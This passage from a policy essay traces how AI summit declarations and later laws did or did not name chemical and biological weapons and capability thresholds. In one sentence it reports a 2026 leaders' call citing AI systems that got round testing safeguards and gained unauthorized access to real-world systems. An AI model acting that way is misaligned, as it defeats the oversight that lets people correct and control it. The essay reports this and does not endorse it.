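An early draft promised "clear monitoring" of the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. By 30 January that promise had gone, and participants only noted the commitments. The main ones were the Seoul pledges, which require AI companies to set thresholds, and some companies have defined theirs in terms of chemical and biological weapons. Governments that monitored the pledges would therefore have had to look at those thresholds, so the promise of monitoring is the closest any known Paris draft came to addressing such weapons.

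The Paris statement also dropped the reference to the network of safety institutes. Hersey treated this as part of the downgrading of safety. The omission mattered because the institutes test models for dangerous capabilities. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the British institute, told Transformer that the leaked draft had nothing concrete on "government testing of AI systems".

But the organisers may have dropped the network simply because they had given up the new forum and no longer needed to list its contributors. In December the network's role was to contribute to that forum, but the leaked draft leaves the forum out. Participants instead promised to start a dialogue and a scientific panel through the UN and to avoid "duplication".

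Both changes happened by 30 January, and the record doesn't show who wanted them. Donald Trump took office on 20 January, so his officials had a little time to ask for changes. EU officials had longer, and the Council recorded that the final version reflected their feedback. The French could also have made the cuts without being asked.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which has a section on biological and chemical attacks, appeared when the wording was nearly settled, too late to influence the first drafts. Even interested participants had not finished it. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told its lead author that it was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 pages, according to Hersey. However, the drafters could have used the interim version from Seoul.

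### The footnote on civil uses

A footnote to the first word of the title limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI. The footnote appears in the 7 February copy and the published statement, but not in the leaked draft as Transformer printed it.

The footnote to the title may be missing from the leaked draft only because it was lost in copying. The Prime Minister of Canada's web copy of the final statement, for example, omits all three footnotes. But the Council's phrase "a minor update in the title" fits the addition of a footnote, especially since the title's wording is the same in the leaked draft and the final statement. The French therefore probably added the footnote between 4 and 7 February.

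If so, EU governments may have approved the statement without the footnote. According to the Council, their vote closed at 19:09 on 6 February and covered the version submitted two days earlier. Officials apparently thought the footnote too minor to require another vote.

The statement already omitted weapons in January, so a footnote from February can't explain the omission. Even if everyone understood from the start that the statement would cover only civil uses, that would not have excluded weapons. A terrorist who gets help from a commercial model, as the Seoul ministers feared, is using AI for a criminal purpose, not a military one. And if the footnote is right that previous summits took the same approach, the Seoul ministers named chemical and biological weapons while following it.

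The footnote more likely concerned military AI. The participants mentioned humanitarian law, so without the footnote a reader might have thought that the statement covered military uses. France was also holding separate talks on military AI that week. Some EU governments may have worried about the Commission endorsing a text on defence, which they prefer to control themselves, though no document gives this as the reason. At most, the footnote would have been a convenient reason to refuse a sentence on weapons if someone had proposed one in the final days.

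### Weapons in the military declarations

The French defence ministry held its Military Talks at the École Militaire on the afternoon of 10 February, according to *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, an article from the Dutch think tank HCSS. Supporters issued a Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems. They pledged not to let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to France's submission to the UN, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*.

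HCSS counted 26 supporters of the declaration, mainly European. The *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) gives 27, and France later gave 28, presumably because more countries joined. Although the declaration has "weapon" in its title, it concerns armies, not terrorists.

France came closer to addressing that problem in its UN submission. French officials warned that AI could spread to non-state actors, who might use off-the-shelf civilian technology to mount surprise attacks. They were more hopeful about chemical weapons, suggesting that AI could predict unknown production routes and ingredients so that inspectors could recognise them and prevent anyone from developing the weapons. The same predictions would also interest someone who wanted to make one. French officials could evidently discuss these subjects in a paper on military AI, even though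 the civil statement left them out.

In September 2024, before the Paris summit, officials meeting in Seoul adopted REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a "Blueprint for Action" from a series of summits on military AI. Its paragraph on human control over nuclear weapons begins with the need to stop AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction "by state and non-state actors including terrorist groups". This wording is broader than the ministers' statement from the Seoul AI summit four months earlier, because it covers governments as well as non-state groups, and "weapons of mass destruction" includes nuclear weapons.

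The participants in Paris acknowledged about ten other AI initiatives, including the work of the UN, the G7 and the African Union, but not the Blueprint. This makes it less likely that they left out weapons because they thought the military summits had dealt with them. If the French had wanted to leave weapons to those summits, they could have said so in a clause. The summits would also have been an uncertain substitute. China had not signed the Blueprint, and Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only about a third of the countries at the next meeting, in February 2026, agreed to the declaration, with the United States and China both opting out.

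### The French and Indian case for a different summit

The French changed the series' name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit". *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes a podcast in which Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy, who led the preparations, explained why. She thought talk of safety tends to dwell on risks and so holds people back. She chose "action" to show that, by their third summit, governments were "not just meeting to meet". Her programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (where weapons would have belonged), and global governance.

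France also had an economic argument. Bouverot had led a government commission on AI, whose report largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The commission suggested that people were using these risks to justify barriers to entry that would keep AI under the control of the companies that already dominated it, many of them American.

Anyone who accepts that argument has reason to distrust even a reasonable-sounding sentence about terrorists. Governments could cite it to justify testing rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't, or to restrict open models, which a developer can't recall after people have downloaded them. France's leading developer, Mistral AI, supports open models. Neuillé puts its value at over $6 billion and says France had tried to weaken the EU's AI legislation, partly to protect the company. In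 the Paris statement, participants said they wanted to avoid "market concentration" and to focus on open models.

This gives France a motive, but no French official is on record as keeping weapons out of the statement to protect Mistral. Mistral also already existed when France endorsed the Seoul statement, which mentions weapons.

India, the co-chair, had its own reasons to prefer the wider agenda. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the summit that "we must democratize technology" and called for open-source systems and unbiased data. Hersey reported that India was already building low-cost digital services and selling government technology abroad, and that Indian speakers seemed impatient for progress. For a country in that position, the most likely harm from AI is missing out on benefits that go to others. The summit's public-interest AI platform was partly a response to this concern. Its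 nine founding members, listed in a footnote by the Élysée, include India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

Some outside observers agreed with the change. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats "welcome", although they considered the summit a missed opportunity overall. A commentary on eTrade for all praised the organisers for turning from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones. Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that he had attended many government events that produced only "statements and handshakes and warm words", and that the Paris summit's new institutions and funding were far more important than its communiqué.

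These are good reasons to discuss jobs, energy and access to AI, but weaker reasons to leave out weapons, since one sentence on weapons would not have displaced any of those subjects. The hosts in Seoul had already broadened the agenda to innovation and inclusivity, and the ministers still addressed weapons. A biological attack is also a poor example of a speculative long-term risk, because governments have treated it as a present danger for decades.

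### Did France think the risks were "science fiction"?

In an interview before the summit, Bouverot used the phrase "no evidence" about AI systems escaping human control and "science fiction" about the mood at the time of Bletchley. The interviewer didn't ask her about weapons in that exchange, and she didn't mention them. Transformer reported more broadly that she had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and asserted that there was "no evidence" for them.

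Banners in the main hall of the Paris summit promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. In another RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that existential risk was dismissed as science fiction from the opening address onwards.

Terrorists have used chemical weapons before. In 1995 members of a Japanese cult killed passengers on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve agent. The safety report had found growing evidence that AI adds to this risk, though how much is uncertain. Bouverot also said in the interview that she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed, and by that test there was a stronger case for including weapons in the statement than for including loss of control.

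Her scepticism may still have contributed indirectly to the omission of weapons. Governments at Bletchley had put misuse and loss of control in the same sentence, and people continued to discuss both as "safety". An organiser who found talk of losing control of AI embarrassing could have cut back the whole subject without considering terrorists separately. This explanation fits the evidence better than a deliberate decision to exclude weapons, though it remains an inference.

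The summit programme also fits this explanation. According to *Is the all-action Paris AI summit more about France* (Hersey, 2025), the risks of frontier AI were among the first day's topics, so the French had not excluded them. But Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that presentations on new security threats took place in hotels around Paris, and that discussion of the safety report ended up in a back room. The French government was still interested in testing models. On 3 February, a week before the summit, it announced its own counterpart to the safety institutes, as Neuillé notes.

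### The reported American demand

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's second-hand account, The Times reported on the summit's first day that the United States had made it a condition that the statement not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The Times's article of 11 February, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, reports different objections, saying that the Americans had pushed to remove language about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and about international frameworks. The Financial Times article *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* cites an official present for the talks, who said that language on multilateralism had put the United States off.

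If the Americans did ask for all this, the French refused almost all of it. "Inclusive" and "sustainable" are in the title of the final statement. Participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and cited the UN several times.

Existential risk is the only item on any of these lists that is missing from the final statement, and it was already missing from the leaked draft. Trump's officials could have caused that omission only if they made their demand within ten days of taking office and the French gave way at once on this point while resisting the others. That isn't impossible, since the French organisers didn't want the phrase either and could have conceded it without losing anything they wanted. But none of the accounts mentions weapons, and a group that wants to poison a crowd does not threaten human existence, so a government could easily reject language about extinction and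 still accept a sentence about terrorists.

### A text for more than 100 countries

The size of the summit made agreement harder. Paris had more than 1,000 participants, according to CSIS, several times as many as Bletchley. The French had an incentive to avoid any detail that might provoke an objection, which probably explains much of the statement's vagueness.

This explanation is less convincing for chemical and biological weapons, which almost every country has already renounced. The military summit in Seoul drew nearly as many countries and still produced a text on weapons of mass destruction, though not all signed. The French also included market concentration and open models, which were surely more contentious than the use of toxins by terrorists.

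The French also invited organisations other than governments to sign. The Élysée list includes a European consumer group, the university Sciences Po and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. These bodies have no obligations under the weapons conventions, so a passage like the one from Seoul would have looked odd above their names. The drafters could have avoided this by writing the passage on behalf of governments only.

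### Why did the United States and Britain refuse to sign?

The reported American objections all concerned things that were in the statement, so the United States did not refuse to sign because weapons were missing. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about safety, and he warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Before the summit, Bradley told Transformer that signing a text like the leaked draft would not be in the new administration's interests, and that Britain should consider declining too if the United States did.

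The British prime minister's spokesman said that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". This is the only known official complaint about the statement that comes close to the subject of weapons. British officials had been warning since 2023 about the use of AI to make biological and chemical weapons, and Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, where a joint statement named those weapons. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as CSIS notes.

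The complaint may therefore have been sincere, and weapons may have been part of it. But the spokesman did not mention them, and other British explanations differ. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that it left too much out. Computer Weekly reported another explanation, that Britain would only sign initiatives in its "national interests". Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether Britain objected to any particular part of the statement or was trying to stay on good terms with Trump and American investors.

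No report says whether the British asked for a passage on national security. They could have, since the leaked draft was public before the summit began and they had presumably seen others. If the French had refused such a request, the spokesman would probably have mentioned it when explaining Britain's decision not to sign. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reports that Britain signed the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day, so it wasn't boycotting the French.

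EU governments could also have objected by attaching a comment to the vote that closed on 6 February. Five of them, including France, had endorsed the Seoul statement less than nine months earlier. The only comment in the Council record is Italy's reservation about the public-interest AI platform.

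## What became of Seoul's promise, and have later texts named these weapons?

Governments missed the deadline they set at Seoul, and no group of them seems to have adopted a shared threshold for weapons risks since. By the time of the Paris summit, they had a survey, a list of principles and a two-hour panel discussion. The New Delhi declaration that followed names none of these weapons, but texts from the G7 and a small group convened by France named them again in late 2026. Laws in the EU, California and New York now define the danger more precisely than any of the declarations.

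### What W3 asked for

In paragraph W3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, governments planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and, as a separate task, to define the capabilities that could create it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk threshold by the probability and severity of harm, and a capability threshold by what a model can do and the safeguards it would then need. It reserves the term "red line" for a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

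Converting one kind of threshold into the other is difficult. To use invented figures, suppose governments agreed that a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a mass poisoning was severe, and that 20 groups a year attempt one, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The total risk is then about 1 in 5,000, which is below the limit. A model that raised each group's chance to 1 in 10,000 would push the total to about 1 in 500, which is above it. But an evaluator can't work this out by testing the model alone, because somebody also has to estimate how many groups would try, how good they are, and how often the model would make an attempt succeed that would otherwise have failed.

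Ministers did not name a government or an organisation to lead this work, and nobody had to report on progress.

### Surveys and principles

The OECD, a policy research organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, came closest to doing the work promised at Seoul. In the summer of 2024 it held a public consultation on how governments or companies could set specific thresholds and what requirements should apply to systems that exceeded them. Schuett and colleagues then surveyed experts in September and October. They invited 379 people and 166 took part, though not all answered every question.

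The experts agreed on much of the process. They thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, that authorities should be able to enforce them, and that a company that crosses one should say so publicly. They also worried that companies might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. But they disagreed about how to set particular thresholds and how many there should be, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. The survey may have overstated support for thresholds because, as Schuett and colleagues admit, its questions could have implied that they were desirable. When they published the results in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, they wrote that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

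Some of the researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD (2025), they told the group that the Seoul summit had highlighted the importance of thresholds. Participants compared thresholds to speed limits, saying they make sense where danger rises steeply past a certain point but may not suit every risk. Some pointed out that the level of risk is a question of fact, while deciding how much to tolerate is a value judgement. Others saw a "significant gap" between what people could measure and what they wanted to measure.

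A week later the government bodies that test AI models met in San Francisco and launched a network with members from nine countries and the European Commission, according to the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The network was the obvious body to draft a threshold, because its members had technical staff and some had access to unreleased models. Instead it issued the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which sets out six qualities of a good assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility. The statement mentions thresholds once, as an example of a criterion an assessor might use. It names no weapon, and members "retain flexibility" to make their own trade-offs between risks and benefits.

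The institutes may not have thought W3 was addressed to them. They traced their joint statement to Bletchley, the companies' pledges and the Seoul Statement of Intent (the leaders' annex on safety science), but did not cite the ministers' text. The European Commission, whose AI Office coordinated the statement with the British, announced that participants at the meeting would discuss how to take the work further before Paris. No proposal for a threshold is known to have resulted.

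### The last week before the deadline

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the British institute held an official side event at a university outside the city. The OECD's announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cites the "ambition to identify thresholds" that ministers had agreed at Seoul. The session is the clearest case of officials taking up W3 by name. Its panels included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the British institute, and experts on nuclear and aviation safety.

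The participants did not agree on a threshold, and the session doesn't seem to have been designed to produce one. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account published afterwards, describes a debate about whether AI could copy the way older industries set thresholds. American aviation rules, for instance, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Some participants pointed out that aircraft makers have long accident records to work from, whereas frontier models are new, keep changing and have thousands of uses. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when discussion of its thresholds began. The account ends with open questions about how to measure risk, how to build consensus and what to do when a model crosses a threshold, and invites anyone working on them to write to the British technology department.

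Measurement difficulties only partly explain this. According to the same account, AI developers often already had thresholds for CBRN risks, cyberattacks and autonomy. These thresholds were rough, but governments could have adopted rough ones too. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, quoted the Seoul statement when it called for interim international thresholds at the Paris summit.

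A company has an easier task, though, because it can choose a threshold alone and revise it later. Governments would have had to agree on a threshold and then decide what to do about a model that crossed it, which might belong to a company in one of their own countries. The American officials who had hosted the San Francisco meeting left office in January, and the French hosts had other priorities. By then, W3 probably had no one responsible for it, despite many people being interested in it.

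EU governments do share one threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But the governments had settled on that figure by December 2023, five months before Seoul. It also measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do. The experts in the survey widely agreed that a computing threshold should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

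### New Delhi

The official text of the next summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) is further from Seoul's wording than the Paris statement is. It does not mention misuse of any kind, including biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. The words "risk", "safety" and "harm" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times.

The closest passage is a short section called "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The phrase "security aspects" could presumably include weapons, but it is broad enough to include stolen passwords as well.

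The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026, nine days before the date in the declaration's preamble, has the same section word for word. Most of the later changes in the body of the text corrected grammar and spelling. That draft was already a revision, so an earlier one could have mentioned weapons, but nothing suggests that it did.

The 89 endorsers on the official list are 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune counted 88 at the close of the summit, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal, later gave 91, so a few probably joined late. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and Israel, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries that had refused to sign in Paris.

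Of the 27 countries that endorsed the Seoul statement in May 2024, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed New Delhi's in February 2026. These 25 governments had accepted a sentence about chemical and biological weapons and later endorsed a text without one. A government's endorsement of a text that omits these weapons is therefore poor evidence that it objects to mentioning them.

After the Paris summit, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggested in a RUSI commentary that future summits run on two tracks. One would continue Bletchley's work on frontier AI, and the other would explore AI in the public interest with a larger group. Nobody adopted this plan, but what happened in 2026 somewhat resembled it. The broad summit in New Delhi dealt with access and development, while smaller groups discussed the dangers elsewhere.

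### The smaller groups of 2026

In September 2026 leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Finnish copy lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total as 21 countries, perhaps by counting Finland twice, since its president and prime minister both signed.) Nine of the 20 countries had endorsed the Seoul statement. France, Britain, the United States and China are not on the list.

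The leaders named no weapon. Their example of danger was AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", which concerns control more than terrorism. But they returned to Seoul's idea of thresholds. They called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". W3 had no such consequence attached. Someone would still have to set the thresholds, as the leaders proposed none.

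The G7 came closer to Seoul's wording. *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reports that G7 leaders meeting at Évian in June promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Their digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France, as chair, issued a statement on AI security. According to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, which draws on the Japanese government's provisional translation, the statement names misuse by malicious actors in cyber activity and in developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

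Nuclear weapons are apparently missing from that list, as they were from Seoul's, although the G7's Hiroshima code of 2023 includes them. A translation is weak evidence of an omission. The document is also a chair's statement, so it doesn't prove that all seven governments accepted the wording, though the United States attended. The ministers discussed setting up a high-level group to coordinate their work on frontier AI but made no decision.

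France went further on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework has a particular focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains".

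The phrase combines Bletchley's word "domains" with the G7's list, CBRN. It covers more weapons than Seoul's clause because it includes nuclear and radiological ones, and it isn't limited to non-state actors. It is also vaguer, because it refers to domains rather than weapons and doesn't describe what kind of help from a model would be dangerous. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, governments will at least be able to compare results, which W3 would have required at some point.

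France hosted the February 2025 summit, whose statement named no weapons. Twenty-one months later, the same president's office released a text that names them, so France probably didn't leave them out of the earlier statement on principle. The two texts aren't fully comparable, though, because models had improved greatly in the meantime, and a host that needs six governments to agree can write more freely than one that has invited more than a hundred.

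The Élysée's official copy of the new text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among the areas where participants thought results were urgent, but the official Canadian copy omits it. Participants may have disagreed about the word, since verification, which lets outsiders check that everyone is keeping their promises, is often the hardest part of an arms-control agreement. The difference may also be an editing slip.

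*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The resolution limits the dialogue to non-military matters, as a footnote did for the Paris statement. Its list of topics includes safe and trustworthy systems, help for developing countries, human rights and open-source software, but does not mention any weapon.

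No draft is publicly known for the declaration of the 2027 summit, whose host, Switzerland, endorsed Seoul's weapons clause.

### How the laws define the danger

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the EU's code of practice of July 2025 sets out how. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. The European Commission can fine companies that break the Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

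| Text | Weapons | The AI's part | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | "chemical or biological weapons" | Could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" | None |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or increasing an attack's impact | None in the definition |
| California's SB 53 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
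| New York's bill as first passed in 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model, through making or using a weapon | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |

New York's lawmakers later rewrote their act on the Californian model, and it now follows California's definition closely.

All the legal texts include nuclear and radiological weapons, which the Seoul ministers left out. None of these texts limits the danger to non-state actors. "Malicious actors" in the EU code could include a government, and California's definition depends on what the model does, regardless of who is using it. The EU code also covers accidents.

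The word "meaningfully" in Seoul's clause was meant to exclude trivial help, and California's law and the EU code needed a way to do the same. California set a higher bar than the EU code, because a model could be a real help to a beginner and still fall short of an expert. Its law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook doesn't count. Neither Seoul's clause nor the EU code's definition has this exclusion.

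California's definition is also narrower because it sets minimum numbers. Seoul's clause could apply even to a group that poisoned one person. California's definition would not cover that poisoning, though it would cover a model that could foreseeably help the group kill a crowd. Legislators needed a minimum because they were imposing penalties and had to separate catastrophes from ordinary crimes.

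None of these laws contains a shared capability threshold of the kind W3 described. In California, a developer must explain which thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, companies define their own risk tiers and justify them to the Commission. Legislators therefore required companies to set and disclose their own thresholds, without settling the shared ones that governments had failed to define.

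The similarities don't show that any of these laws came from Seoul. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" had been the standard official list for decades, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already applied it to AI.

Wording from other declarations, however, does appear in the AI Act. Recital 110, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law, lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. These include risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is Bletchley's exact wording. The next item refers to lower barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use". EU legislators copied that phrase from the G7's Hiroshima code, including the missing comma after "design". They could not have borrowed Seoul's clause, because the EU gave the Act its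 final approval on 21 May 2024, the day before the Seoul ministers met.

### Is non-binding wording worth anything?

Critics mostly complain that such texts impose no obligations. The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the November 2026 text "lacks teeth", and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. A column in the Deccan Herald after the Paris summit argued that governments should have turned the voluntary commitments of Bletchley and Seoul into requirements to test new systems and share the results. It also called for clearer thresholds and a deadline for binding international law. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed the calls that leaders made at the UN in September 2026, but wrote that the urgency "requires practical solutions" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

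Others think the wording has value even if it imposes no duties. Campos and Touzet regretted that Paris had departed from the "consensus-building efforts" of the earlier summits, which treats consensus as an achievement. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and is not easily satisfied by governments' efforts on AI, told Transformer that Bletchley and Seoul had made "historic progress", although neither created any obligation. The Centre for Future Generations treated the wording as useful by basing its own request on the ministers' sentence, though it didn't argue the point.

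What happened to W3 supports the critics on the main question, because governments set a deadline, missed it, and faced no visible consequences. No minister seems to have publicly explained the failure.

The promise did give people something to cite. The OECD and the British institute used it to introduce their session. Transformer quoted it beside the leaked Paris draft and pointed out that thresholds were "entirely absent". The criticism was effective because ministers had written down a task and a date. The Bletchley Declaration could not have supported it, because governments there only resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The criticism appeared days before the summit, when the French could still have added a sentence, but they didn't.

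The companies' pledges at Seoul complicate the argument about duties, because they were also voluntary and had the same deadline, yet several firms had published frameworks with thresholds by the Paris summit. Some of those firms had started before Seoul, so the pledges don't fully explain the frameworks. Still, each company had promised to produce its own document, and anyone could check whether it existed. The ministers had promised to collaborate on proposals without saying who would write them. Making W3 legally binding would not have fixed that, since a government could have complied by attending a meeting. Naming a government to produce a draft by a certain date might have done more.

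The case for shared terms is stronger, and the AI Act is the best evidence for it. Officials who had to describe a new danger in law used sentences that governments had already accepted. They might well have named the same weapons without the G7, so the declarations may have supplied the words more than the idea. Seoul's clause is more exact than either of the texts they borrowed from, but it has had less of this influence so far. In the November 2026 text, signatories list the earlier work they are building on, including the Hiroshima process and the companies' pledges from Seoul, but they don't mention the ministers' statement, although Canada, France and the Netherlands had endorsed it.
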